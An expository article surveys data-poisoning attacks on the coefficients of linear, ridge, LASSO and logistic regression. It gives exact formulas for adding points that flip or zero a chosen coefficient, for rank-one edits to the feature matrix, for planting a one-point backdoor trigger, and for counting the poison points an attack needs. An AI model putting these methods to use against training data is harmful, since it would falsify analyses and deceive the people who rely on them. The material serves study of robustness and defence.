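# Data-poisoning attacks that target the coefficients of linear models

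## Linear models, their coefficients and what it means to poison them

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a number, called a coefficient, and adding up the results. A fitting procedure chooses the coefficients based on a set of training examples. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those examples to change the fitted model. Most research on poisoning is about attackers who want the model to make mistakes. A smaller body of work, much of it on linear and logistic regression, is about attackers who want the coefficients to take certain values, for instance to make a harmful exposure appear protective.

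### Four models and how they fit

Each training example i consists of a vector of features xᵢ (such as a patient's age and weight, or the frequencies of words in an email) and a response yᵢ, the quantity to predict. A model with coefficient vector β gives the example the score xᵢᵀβ, the sum of each feature times its coefficient. One feature is usually a constant 1, and its coefficient is the intercept. With n examples, fitting means finding the β that minimizes a total called the fitting objective.

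| Model | Response | Fitting objective |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | a number | ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² |
| Ridge regression | a number | ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + (λ/2)‖β‖² |
| LASSO | a number | ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖₁ |
| Logistic regression | one of two classes, +1 or −1 | Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀβ)) + (λ/2)‖β‖² |

Least squares squares the residuals yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ, the gaps between actual and predicted responses, so large gaps add disproportionately to the loss. The factor of ½ simplifies the derivative without changing the solution. Ridge regression adds a penalty (regularisation) based on ‖β‖², the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls all of them toward zero with strength λ. LASSO instead penalises ‖β‖₁, the sum of their absolute values. This sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so LASSO also selects features. Logistic regression converts the score xᵢᵀβ into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−xᵢᵀβ)),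 that the example belongs to class +1, and its loss is large when the model gives the true class a low probability.

Papers write these objectives with different constants, which matters when comparing penalty strengths. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a study of poisoning in linear regression, averages the squared residuals, so its penalty strength c corresponds to λ = nc/2 in the summed form above. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) sums the losses but writes the penalty as c‖β‖², so λ = 2c. Costa and colleagues point out that, with summed losses, a fixed λ weighs less against the average loss as the training set grows. Each point an attacker adds therefore weakens the penalty slightly, which does not happen when the losses are averaged.

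For ridge and logistic regression with λ > 0, the fitting objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the gradient, the vector of the objective's slopes in each coefficient, is zero. This is the first-order optimality condition:

- Ridge: −Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) xᵢ + λβ = 0
- Logistic: −Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢxᵢ + λβ = 0, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's true class

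Each example pulls the coefficients along the line of its feature vector. The strength of the pull is the residual in ridge regression, and one minus the probability the model assigns to the true class in logistic regression. At the fitted coefficients, all the pulls and the penalty balance. For ridge regression, this condition has the explicit solution β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the feature vectors, y lists the responses and I is the identity matrix. Logistic regression has no such formula, so software finds β̂ by repeated small steps. LASSO's objective has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero, so a coefficient stays at zero as long as the data pull on it with a strength of λ or less.

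Let g(β) be the left-hand side of the condition computed on the n clean examples, penalty included. This clean gradient is zero at the honest fit and, when that fit is unique, nonzero everywhere else. If an attacker wants to move the fit to another vector β* by adding points, the gradients of those points at β* must sum to −g(β*) to cancel the clean gradient there.

### Reading a coefficient, and falsifying one

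People fit linear models both to make predictions and to interpret the coefficients. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) describes the usual interpretation, in which a larger coefficient indicates a stronger relationship between feature and response, especially after ridge or LASSO fitting. The sign gives the direction in which the response moves when the feature increases. However, coefficient sizes are comparable only between features on a common scale, and each coefficient describes how the response changes with its feature when the other features are held fixed.

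An attacker who alters a coefficient can mislead people who use it to judge a variable's effect. Shrinking the coefficient makes a relevant variable look irrelevant, and reversing its sign makes a cause of harm look like a benefit. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) give the example of an attacker who wants to mislead an expert interpreting a model by reversing the coefficient for whether a patient received a vaccine while leaving all the others unchanged. Checking predictive accuracy may not reveal such an attack, because quite different coefficient vectors can predict about equally well when features carry overlapping information. An attacker may also want to exploit the altered coefficient later as a backdoor into the system that uses the model, as Li and colleagues mention.

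*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) gives a small example using the number of days that Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares on these 101 points gives a slope of about −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. A hypothetical attacker wants to hide the trend with the smallest edit that brings the slope to zero, and can change the recorded counts but not the years. The best attack depends on how the size of the edit is measured. If the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record by subtracting about five days from the count for 1900, adding about five to the count for 2000, and changing the years between by proportionally less. If the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes, the best attack changes only the count for 2000, by roughly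 170 days. The tilt would be hard to see among ordinary year-to-year variation, but anyone who plotted the data would notice the single edit.

Mei and Zhu describe such goals as "fictitious but illustrative". The description also fits the evidence on coefficient attacks generally, which comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker, mostly on public datasets. Poisoning does happen outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, the manipulation of search engines' auto-complete suggestions, and a campaign of mislabelled pictures aimed at Google's image search. None of these cases concerns the coefficients of a regression.

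### What the attacker can change, know and spend

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) also lets the attacker delete samples. A poison point is a sample that the attacker has inserted or modified, and k is the number of poison points.

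Within an example, the attacker may control the features, the response or both. Mei and Zhu's attack on logistic regression changes only the features. In their report on submodular attacks, the attacker only flips labels from one class to the other. Costa and colleagues fix the labels of the added points in advance and let the attacker choose the features. Linear regression gives the attacker more options than classification because the response can take any value in a range. Jagielski and colleagues found that choosing the response together with the features made their attacks considerably stronger.

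Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses to queries, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Not all papers follow this usage. Jagielski and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who lacks the training set but knows the features and the learning algorithm, and who prepares the attack on a substitute dataset that they collect. This is gray-box by NIST's definitions. Most work on coefficients gives the attacker full knowledge, which Mei and Zhu admit is a strong assumption. Cinà and colleagues note that this assumption is useful for worst-case analysis. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything should also hold against one who has the same means and knows less.

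The poisoning budget limits the number of poison points and how large or unusual each may be. Jagielski and colleagues express the number as a poisoning rate, k/(n + k), and remark that studies rarely go above 20%, since someone who poisons crowdsourced data or network traffic can control only a small share of it. Other papers quote k/n, which is higher for the same attack. The largest budget in Costa and colleagues' experiments, 20% of n, is a poisoning rate of about 17%.

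Least squares also needs a limit on size because one record with an unrestricted response can be enough for the attack, as at Lake Mendota. Li and colleagues cap the length of the vector formed by the added point's features and response. A more common rule rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and confines the poison points to that range. This still allows combinations of values that no real record contains, and fractional values for features that only take whole numbers, so a worst case computed under the rule may overstate what a realistic attacker could achieve. A budget can also weight each change. In their label-flipping experiment on 699 breast-tumour records, Mei and Zhu gave every label a random weight between 1 and 10 and capped the total weight of the flipped labels at 700.

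### Three aims

Let β̂ now denote the coefficients fitted to the poisoned data, and let ℓ(β; x, y) denote the loss of the model with coefficients β on one example (x, y). Ma and colleagues distinguish three aims an attacker can have and give a formula for each.

- **Reaching a target model:** minimise ½‖β̂ − β*‖²
- **Forcing chosen predictions:** minimise (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(β̂; xⱼ, tⱼ), where x₁, …, xₘ are the inputs that interest the attacker and tⱼ is the response the attacker wants for each
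- **Raising overall error:** maximise (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(β̂; xⱼ, yⱼ), where the yⱼ are the true responses

Parameter-targeting attacks have goals defined in terms of the coefficients. The first formula is the standard case, but the attacker need not specify a target for every coefficient. Li and colleagues minimise or maximise the size of a single coefficient, and in a harder version also try to keep the others unchanged. Mei and Zhu also describe a "repulsive" attacker, who has no target coefficients and only wants β̂ to be far from the fit to unpoisoned data.

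An attacker who targets coefficients must first choose a target vector, β*. To make a spam filter ignore the word "credit", Mei and Zhu copied the data, set that word's frequency to zero in every email of the copy, fitted logistic regression to it, and used the resulting coefficients as β*. An attacker who cares only about predictions can also use a target vector, since the coefficients determine every prediction. The attacker chooses a β* that gives the desired predictions, then poisons the training data to move the fitted coefficients toward it. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) takes this approach for intelligent transportation systems, on the grounds that designing a suitable target is often easy but designing training data that lead to it is not.

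An attacker with a target β* also knows when to stop, because the distance ‖β̂ − β*‖ cannot fall below zero. Someone who maximises error cannot easily tell whether a worse fit was possible. Even so, much of the experimental work on regression studies attacks that maximise error. The general taxonomies by NIST and by Cinà and colleagues also classify poisoning mainly by its effect on predictions, either overall or on selected inputs, so an attack meant to mislead someone reading a coefficient does not fit neatly into either class.

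### An optimisation inside an optimisation

All three aims lead to the same kind of problem. Let D be the poisoned dataset and C the attacker's cost (for the error-raising aim, the error with a minus sign). The attacker solves

minimise C(β̂(D)) over every dataset D that the budget allows,

where β̂(D) is the β that minimises Σ ℓ(β; x, y) + (λ/2)‖β‖², summed over the examples in D.

This is a bilevel problem. The attacker optimises over data in the outer problem, and the learner fits its model as usual in the inner one. The attacker never sets β̂ directly, and evaluates each candidate dataset only by the model that the learner would fit to it.

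Mei and Zhu note that two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves the problem NP-complete even if both levels are linear, the outer one has a single variable and every variable lies between 0 and 1. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) show that the difficulty rises a level above NP when polynomials replace the linear functions, and conclude that some regularity in the inner problem is necessary.

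These are worst-case results for broad classes of problems, and they do not show how hard it is to poison a ridge or logistic regression. In those models the inner problem is smooth and unconstrained, and it has exactly one solution when λ > 0. One can therefore replace it with its equivalent first-order condition, which reduces the two levels to one. Li and colleagues obtain the exact optimum for the simplest attack on least squares, which adds a single point to target a single coefficient.

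With more poison points, the problem becomes hard again for a different reason. The first-order condition multiplies the points' unknown features by the unknown coefficients, so the problem is no longer convex, and a search can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution. Discrete choices add to the difficulty. An attacker who alters existing records must decide which k of the n to change, and one who poisons categorical features such as blood type cannot adjust them in small steps. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) treats the categorical case for ridge regression, but according to Costa and colleagues, only toy examples of it could be solved to a proven optimum.

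Costa and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a provably optimal attack on logistic regression when the attacker wants to raise the loss on the clean data. They ran four versions of a global solver on eight datasets at four budgets, with an hour for each run, and none of the 128 runs certified that it had found the best attack. In the smallest case, the training set had 64 examples and the attacker controlled three poison points with nine free features each, or 27 numbers in all. After an hour, the solver still could not rule out an attack 9% more damaging than the best one found. Ordinary local search produced effective attacks in under a second on average on seven of the eight datasets, and in about a minute at most on the eighth. An attacker doesn't need the certificate, but a defender who wants to know the worst damage possible with a given budget does, because a successful attack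 gives only a lower bound on that damage.

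## What one added point does to the coefficients

When an attacker adds one point to a least-squares dataset, an exact formula gives the new coefficients without refitting the model. The formula also shows which points change the fit most.

### The update formula

Let β₀ be the coefficients that least squares fits to the n clean examples, and let A = (XᵀX)⁻¹. This inverse exists as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The attacker adds a point with features x₀ and response y₀, which changes the fitted coefficients to β̂.

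For least squares, the clean gradient at β̂ is XᵀX(β̂ − β₀). The pull of the added point must cancel it. That pull is x₀ times the residual the point still has under the new fit, r̂ = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂. Therefore

XᵀX(β̂ − β₀) = x₀r̂, or β̂ − β₀ = Ax₀r̂.

To find r̂, multiply both sides of the second equation by x₀ᵀ. The left side becomes r − r̂, where r = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀ is the point's residual under the clean fit. The right side becomes hr̂, where h = x₀ᵀAx₀. So r̂ = r/(1 + h), and

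**β̂ = β₀ + Ax₀r / (1 + x₀ᵀAx₀).**

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) derives the same result with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for updating the inverse of a matrix. The formula also holds for ridge regression if A is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. Only approximate versions exist for logistic regression, because the gradient of the loss on each clean example changes nonlinearly with the coefficients.

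For example, a model has one feature and no intercept, its XᵀX (the sum of the squared feature values) is 10, and its clean coefficient is 1. The attacker adds x₀ = 2 with y₀ = −6. The clean model predicts 2 at this point, so r = −8. With A = 0.1, h is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and the coefficient changes by 0.1 × 2 × (−8)/1.4 = −1.143. The new coefficient is −2/14 = −0.143, so the added point has changed its sign.

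With a single feature, the formula simplifies to a weighted average of the clean coefficient and the slope of the line from the origin to the added point, −6/2 = −3. The clean coefficient has weight XᵀX = 10, and the slope has weight x₀² = 4. The number of clean examples affects the result through XᵀX, which is 10 for ten records with feature values of ±1 and 1,000 for a thousand such records. With a thousand records, the same point would lower the coefficient only from 1 to 0.984.

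### Residual, leverage and direction

The table shows what other points would do to the same model.

| x₀ | y₀ | Residual r | h | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.4 | −0.143 |
| 5 | −6 | −11 | 2.5 | −0.571 |
| 100 | −6 | −106 | 1,000 | −0.059 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

For fixed features, the shift in the coefficients is proportional to the residual, so a point on the clean fit leaves them unchanged, however extreme its features are. If a point at x₀ can move the targeted coefficient at all, an attacker who can choose any response can set that coefficient to any value. In the example, any response below −5 at x₀ = 2 makes the coefficient negative, and a response of −12 makes it −1.

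h measures leverage, or how unusual the point's features are compared with the clean data. Statistics textbooks usually define leverage as h/(1 + h), the value for a point already in the dataset, which always lies between 0 and 1. The new fit closes this fraction of the gap between prediction and response at the added point. At x₀ = 2 the fraction is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. At x₀ = 100 it is 99.9%, so the fitted line passes almost exactly through the added point. But a line from the origin to (100, −6) is nearly flat, so the coefficient ends up close to zero. An attacker who can't go below a response of −6 does best with x₀ a little above 5.

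With several features, the coefficients move in the direction of Ax₀, which generally differs from the direction of x₀ because multiplying by A stretches the directions in which the clean data vary little. Suppose two features each have a sum of squares of 10 and the sum of their products is 9, so they are strongly correlated. A point with features (1, 1) follows the correlation, and a residual r moves each coefficient by 0.048r. A point with features (1, −1) goes against it, and the same residual moves the coefficients by 0.333r in opposite directions, seven times as far. Checking each feature separately would not reveal the second point, because neither 1 nor −1 is an unusual value.

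The direction of x₀ also determines which coefficients move. To change only coefficient j, the attacker can choose x₀ proportional to column j of XᵀX, since Ax₀ is then zero in every other position. In the two-feature example, the first coefficient moves alone when the features are in the ratio 10 to 9, as in (1, 0.9). Such a point fits the correlation between the features well, and only its response is unusual. However, it has little leverage, so moving the first coefficient by −1 takes a large residual of −11.

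### The best point of a given size

Let η be the limit that Li and colleagues set on the length of the combined vector (x₀, y₀), and write a for column j of A. The attacker who wants to lower coefficient j then minimises its shift,

(aᵀx₀)(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀) / (1 + x₀ᵀAx₀), subject to ‖x₀‖² + y₀² ≤ η².

This is a ratio of two quadratic functions, which is not convex but has an exact solution. The best point uses the whole size limit, so the 1 in the denominator equals (‖x₀‖² + y₀²)/η². After this substitution every term is quadratic, so the ratio depends only on the direction of (x₀, y₀), and its largest and smallest values are eigenvalues of a matrix.

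The numerator is a product of two linear expressions, p = aᵀx₀ and q = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀. Any such product can be written as ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)², which has one positive and one negative part. The matrix therefore has exactly one positive eigenvalue and one negative eigenvalue, and all the others are zero. The eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue gives the point that lowers the coefficient most, and that of the positive eigenvalue gives the point that raises it most. Written out with M = (I + η²A)⁻¹, the limits that Li and colleagues derive are

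- **Lowest value:** (β₀)ⱼ − (η²/2) [aᵀMβ₀ + √(aᵀMa · (1 + β₀ᵀMβ₀))]
- **Highest value:** (β₀)ⱼ − (η²/2) [aᵀMβ₀ − √(aᵀMa · (1 + β₀ᵀMβ₀))]

The attacker can also reach every value in between, because the coefficient varies continuously with the added point. So if the lowest value is negative and the clean coefficient is positive, some permitted point brings the coefficient to exactly zero. The slowest step in the calculation is inverting XᵀX, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features.

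In the one-feature example, the point (2, −6) has length √40, or about 6.3, and lowers the coefficient to −0.14. The point of that length that lowers the coefficient the most is about (3.6, −5.2), which brings it to −0.38. The shortest point that brings the coefficient to zero is about (3.2, −3.2), with a length of 4.5.

The solution treats every entry of x₀ as free, so it doesn't directly cover a model with an intercept, where one entry must equal 1. The size limit also adds up quantities in different units, so recording the response in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes which points fall within it.

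A limit on the size of each point also does little without a limit on the number of points. Li and colleagues note that the attacker can replace one point with K copies of it, each divided by √K. Together, the copies add the same amounts to XᵀX and Xᵀy as the original point, so the fitted coefficients are identical. Each copy looks less extreme, although exact duplicates may attract attention.

### Tests on stock-exchange data

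Li and colleagues tested the attack on 536 records of Istanbul Stock Exchange returns from June 2009 to February 2011, which they predicted from the returns of seven international indexes. For comparison, they generated 10,000 random points, scaled each to the full size limit, and kept the one that did best.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues lowered the fourth coefficient as far as possible with a size limit of 0.2. In another, they brought the fifth as close to zero as possible with a limit of 0.1. In both, they found that a single calculated point changed the targeted coefficient greatly and was much more effective than the best random point. The sixth and seventh coefficients, which they had not targeted, also changed considerably.

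Li and colleagues had the same success with synthetic data, 20 records with ten features drawn from a standard normal distribution. They treat the random points as an approximation to an exhaustive search, and since none did better than the calculated point, they see this as further evidence that the calculated point is optimal. The proof establishes optimality, and the random points add only weak evidence because 10,000 points cover only a small part of the possible directions in eight or eleven dimensions.

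The stock-exchange result depends on a generous size limit. For returns, a length of 0.2 is equivalent to a 20% move in a single index. The data are also unusually easy to attack in one direction, because stock indexes tend to move together and so some combination of the seven hardly varies. The smallest singular value of X measures this variation. It is the minimum length of Xv over all unit vectors v, and Li and colleagues report a value of 0.053. Along the v that gives this minimum, a typical record has a component of only 0.053/√536, or about 0.002. A point with features of length 0.2 in that direction has h = (0.2/0.053)², or about 14, and the new fit would close 93% of the gap at that point.

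The calculated point could stand out as an outlier in scatter plots of the data. Li and colleagues then split it into 16 copies, each a quarter of the original size. The copies looked like normal data, but they raised the share of poison points in the training data from 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Leaving the other coefficients alone

To move one coefficient while keeping the others nearly fixed, Li and colleagues minimise

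½ Σ (change in each other coefficient)² + (w/2) (β̂ⱼ)².

The attacker lowers the objective by shrinking coefficient j if the weight w is positive, or by enlarging it if w is negative. Substituting the update formula turns the objective into a ratio of two fourth-degree polynomials, for which the eigenvalue method does not work. A change of variables removes the denominator, leaving a fourth-degree polynomial to minimise over a ball.

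Li and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation for this problem, which replaces a hard polynomial problem with a convex one over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. Its solution gives a lower bound on the true minimum. Raising the order of the relaxation makes the convex problem larger and gives a bound at least as tight. If a permitted point attains the bound, that point is optimal. In their experiments, order 2 or 3 was always enough to find the global optimum.

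They say little computation is needed, but this applies only to small models. They estimate that at order 2, the amount of computation grows roughly with the ninth power of the number of features.

The experiments compared the relaxation with random points and with projected gradient descent, which improves a point in small steps and moves it back inside the size limit whenever a step leaves it. The descent ran from 100 random starting points. When the aim was to enlarge the fourth coefficient (w = −1), the relaxation did much better than the random points and the average descent run, but the best of the 100 runs came close to it. At a size limit of 1, the relaxation produced the largest fourth coefficient of the methods compared and left the other coefficients almost unchanged.

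When the aim was to shrink the sixth coefficient (w = 1), a size limit of 1 was enough for the relaxation to find a point that set it to zero and left the others unchanged. One point can do this because, by the update formula, an x₀ proportional to column j of XᵀX changes only coefficient j. Gradient descent did about as well as the relaxation up to a limit of about 0.7. Beyond that, its average result got worse as the limit grew, even though a larger limit only gives the attacker more choices. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent tending to end on the boundary of the permitted region. When the limit is large, a point of the maximum size can overshoot a target that a smaller point would hit exactly.

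### Changing the whole feature matrix

An attacker who can edit existing records may not need to add any. Li and colleagues also study rank-one changes, in which the attacker adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to X. Such a change can alter one entry, erase one record or feature, or adjust every record slightly along the same direction. The responses do not change. The limit η now applies to the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

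Once η reaches the smallest singular value of X, which I will write as σ, the attacker can move a coefficient without limit. Let v be the direction in which the clean features vary least, and let u = Xv/σ. The clean coefficients have a component of uᵀy/σ along v. Subtracting ηuvᵀ from X reduces the variation in that direction from σ to σ − η, so the component becomes

uᵀy / (σ − η).

As η approaches σ, the denominator approaches zero and the component grows without bound, unless uᵀy is zero. At η = σ, the features no longer vary along v, so the data cannot determine the component. A change slightly larger than σ reverses the component's sign.

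For the stock-exchange data, this takes a total change of only 0.053. Spread over all 3,752 entries of the feature matrix, that typically changes each return by less than 0.1 percentage points. When features are correlated, an attacker who can edit every record can therefore alter the coefficients with very small changes to the data.

When η is below σ, the problem is still not convex, and Li and colleagues have no method that is guaranteed to find the best attack. They alternate between optimising the column vector and the row vector, solving each step exactly. This converges to a critical point, where no small permitted change improves the attack to first order. On the stock-exchange data, this method found stronger attacks than projected gradient descent, which became unstable as η approached σ.

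They also applied the attack to 1,599 red wines, using 11 chemical measurements to predict a quality score. They aimed to enlarge the coefficient for density, which was very small in the clean model. The attacked model fitted its altered training data well but predicted the quality of other wines extremely badly. As they point out, someone who uses the model on wines without known scores would not notice the errors. A check against trusted records with known scores would reveal them.

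### Planting a backdoor with one point

An attacker needs A and β₀ to calculate the best point, and therefore needs detailed knowledge of the clean data. Planting a backdoor takes much less knowledge. A backdoor makes a model respond in a chosen way to inputs that carry a trigger and normally to other inputs. In a linear model, the trigger can be a fixed vector that the attacker adds to an input's features.

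The simplest case uses a direction in which the clean data do not vary and have no component, such as an image pixel that is always black. Let q be a unit vector in that direction, so that xᵢᵀq = 0 for every clean record. In ridge regression the clean coefficients also have no component along q, because no record pulls them that way and the penalty pulls them toward zero. The attacker adds the point x₀ = sq with a response of B. Then r = B and h = s²/λ, and the update formula gives

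β̂ = β₀ + [sB/(λ + s²)] q.

Predictions for ordinary inputs do not change, since these inputs have no component along q. The model's prediction for x₀ is now Bs²/(λ + s²). With λ = 1 and s = 3, this is 0.9B, so adding x₀ to any input raises its prediction by 0.9B. The attacker can obtain any prediction they want by adding a suitable multiple of x₀.

The same attack works on logistic regression. A point sq labelled +1 scores t when s² = λt(1 + eᵗ), so a score of 1 requires s ≈ 1.9√λ. If ordinary inputs never score below −B, adding Bx₀ to any of them raises its score to at least zero, which puts it in class +1 or on the boundary.

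An attacker who knows of no unused direction can choose one at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given record. With 784 features and 1,000 records, for example, there is a more than 99% chance that every record's angle with a random direction has a cosine between −0.18 and 0.18. The clean records have only small components along such a direction, so they do little to offset the effect of a point placed along it.

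For ridge regression, this leads to a guarantee that does not depend on the individual records. The attacker needs to know the learning method, the number of records n, the penalty λ, a bound R on the length of the clean feature vectors, and a bound B on the size of responses and predictions. Let τ be the bound on the cosines, and suppose the fitted model's prediction for x₀ = sq still falls short of B by more than φ. Measured along x₀, the added point then pulls with a strength of more than φs². The clean records can oppose it with at most 2BnτRs, and the penalty with less than λ(B − φ). If

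φs² > 2BnτRs + λ(B − φ),

the pulls cannot balance, so such a model cannot be the fitted one. A long enough point therefore brings its own prediction to within φ of B whenever the cosine bound holds. To obtain an exact prediction for another input, the attacker also needs the trained model's predictions for that input and for x₀, in order to choose the right multiple of x₀.

This argument can require an absurdly long added point. With 1,000 records, 784 features, B = 1 and φ = 0.1, the point has to be about 3,600 times as long as the bound on the clean records. The argument assumes that every clean record pulls against the attack as strongly as possible, but in practice many of these pulls cancel. The update formula gives a more realistic figure. It implies that h is at least s²/(Σᵢ(xᵢᵀq)² + λ), and for a random direction the sum averages at most nR²/d, where d is the number of features.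 With a small penalty, a point of length about 3.4R is then typically enough to close 90% of the gap between the clean model's prediction and B. Such a point could still fail a check on record length.

The formula also bounds how much one added point can change the predictions for the clean training records. The squared changes sum to at most hr²/(1 + h)², which is never more than r²/4. For a residual of 1 and 1,000 clean records, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.016.

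## How many added points a target model requires

Let G stand for g(β*), the clean gradient at the target model, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) be the poison points. At β*, the optimality condition then becomes the gradient-cancelling condition

**Σⱼ ∇ℓ(β*; xⱼ, yⱼ) = −G,**

where ∇ℓ(β*; x, y) is the gradient of one point's loss at the target. Because the fitting objectives are convex, any points that satisfy it make β* a best fit. The attacker can therefore compute G once and look for points whose gradients add up to −G, without refitting the model during the search. The number of points depends on which gradients a single point can produce.

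### Least squares needs one point

Under squared loss, a point's gradient is −rx, where r = y − xᵀβ* is its residual under the target model. A single point satisfies the condition if rx = G. The attacker can pick any nonzero number c and set

x = cG, y = xᵀβ* + 1/c.

The residual is then 1/c, so rx = G. This works for every target, with or without a ridge penalty, and for any number of clean examples. In the earlier one-feature model, with XᵀX = 10 and a clean coefficient of 1, a target of −1 gives G = 10 × (−1 − 1) = −20. A point at x = 2 has c = −0.1, and its response must be −2 − 10 = −12, which matches the update formula.

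The attacker can choose c to make the features less extreme and the response more extreme, or the reverse, but the size of the residual times the length of x must always equal ‖G‖. Since G is a sum over the clean examples, it grows roughly in proportion to n, so the single point has to be more extreme in a larger dataset.

If the model has an intercept, one entry of x must equal 1, so c must equal 1/G₀, where G₀ is the intercept's entry in G. If G₀ is zero, no single point works. Without a penalty on the intercept, this happens when the clean residuals under the target model sum to zero, for example when the attacker wants to tilt a regression line about the centre of the data. In that case, two points are enough, with residuals r and −r and features that differ by G/r.

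### The limit in logistic regression

In logistic regression a point's gradient at the target is −yx/(1 + exp(y xᵀβ*)). Let t = y xᵀβ*, which is positive when the target model classifies the point correctly. The component of the gradient along β* is then given by

β*ᵀ∇ℓ(β*; x, y) = −t/(1 + eᵗ).

The fraction t/(1 + eᵗ) has a maximum of about 0.2785, at t ≈ 1.28, where the target model gives the point's class a probability of 78%. Moving the point further out makes x longer, but it also makes the point easier to classify, and its weight 1/(1 + eᵗ) shrinks faster than x grows. Each point therefore contributes at least −0.2785, however extreme it is. The contributions must sum to −β*ᵀG, so

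**k ≥ β*ᵀG / 0.2785.**

This limit does not apply to least squares because the attacker can choose a response that keeps the residual large at any x, which is not possible with a class label.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that identical copies of one point attain the limit if the features are unrestricted. When β*ᵀG is positive, the attacker places k points labelled +1 at x = αG, for some α > 0. The whole vector condition then reduces to the single equation

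k · t/(1 + eᵗ) = β*ᵀG, with t = α β*ᵀG,

which has a solution whenever k is at least β*ᵀG/0.2785. When β*ᵀG is zero or negative and the target is not already the clean fit, one point is enough.

For example, suppose the clean data are 100 points at x = 1, half in class +1 and half in class −1, and the model has no intercept and no penalty. The clean coefficient is 0, and the clean gradient at a target β* is G = 100/(1 + exp(−β*)) − 50. For a target of 0.5, G is 12.25 and β*G is 6.12, so the attacker needs 6.12/0.2785 = 21.99, or 22 points. For a target of 5, G is 49.33 and β*G is 246.7, so the attacker needs 886 points, almost nine times the number of clean points.

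An attacker with too few points to reach a target can still move the coefficient part of the way there. The table gives the largest coefficient that k points can produce in this example, and where to put them.

| Added points | Largest coefficient | Feature value of each added point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.8 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 886 | 5.00 | 0.26 |

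The best points to add for the largest target are closer to zero than the clean points. At x = 1, a model with a coefficient of 5 assigns class +1 a probability of 99.3%, so a point there has a weight of only 0.0067, and the attacker would need 7,371 of them.

### Long targets and short ones

β*ᵀG measures how fast the clean objective rises as the target vector is scaled up. If it is positive, shortening β* slightly would lower the clean objective, which includes the penalty, and the poison points have to offset this decrease. The limit therefore restricts the length of β* much more than its direction. A poison point can have any component perpendicular to β* without changing t, so the attacker can cancel the perpendicular part of G without adding more points.

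As a target shrinks toward zero, β*ᵀG also shrinks and eventually falls below 0.2785. One unrestricted point can therefore give the coefficient vector any direction if the vector is short enough. Suppose the clean data are 100 points at x = 1, and 75 of them are in class +1. The clean coefficient is then log 3, or about 1.10. Adding a single point at x = −83.3, also labelled +1, changes the coefficient to −0.01. The sign is now wrong, but the coefficient is so small that a reader who looked at its size would conclude that the feature has almost no effect.

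If a classifier assigns classes by the sign of the score, halving β* makes it less confident but doesn't change its decisions. An attacker who cares only about the decisions or the signs of the coefficients can therefore target a shorter vector, which needs fewer added points. This doesn't work for an attacker who wants a particular coefficient to have a large effect.

### Teaching a model with no clean data

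The same count appears in research on machine teaching, where a teacher who knows the learning algorithm designs a training set to produce a chosen model. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, define the teaching dimension of a model as the size of the smallest training set from which the learner obtains exactly that model. A teacher is in the position of an attacker who faces no clean data, so only the penalty opposes them and G = λβ*. For a nonzero β* and no intercept, the teaching dimensions are

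- **Ridge regression:** 1
- **Logistic regression:** λ‖β*‖²/0.2785, rounded up

For ridge regression, Liu and Zhu's teaching point has features aβ* and response (λ + a²‖β*‖²)/a, for any nonzero a. This is the one-point construction above with G = λβ*. For logistic regression, their teaching set repeats a single point along β*. When λ = 1 and the target has length 3, the set contains 33 copies of a point of length about 0.35.

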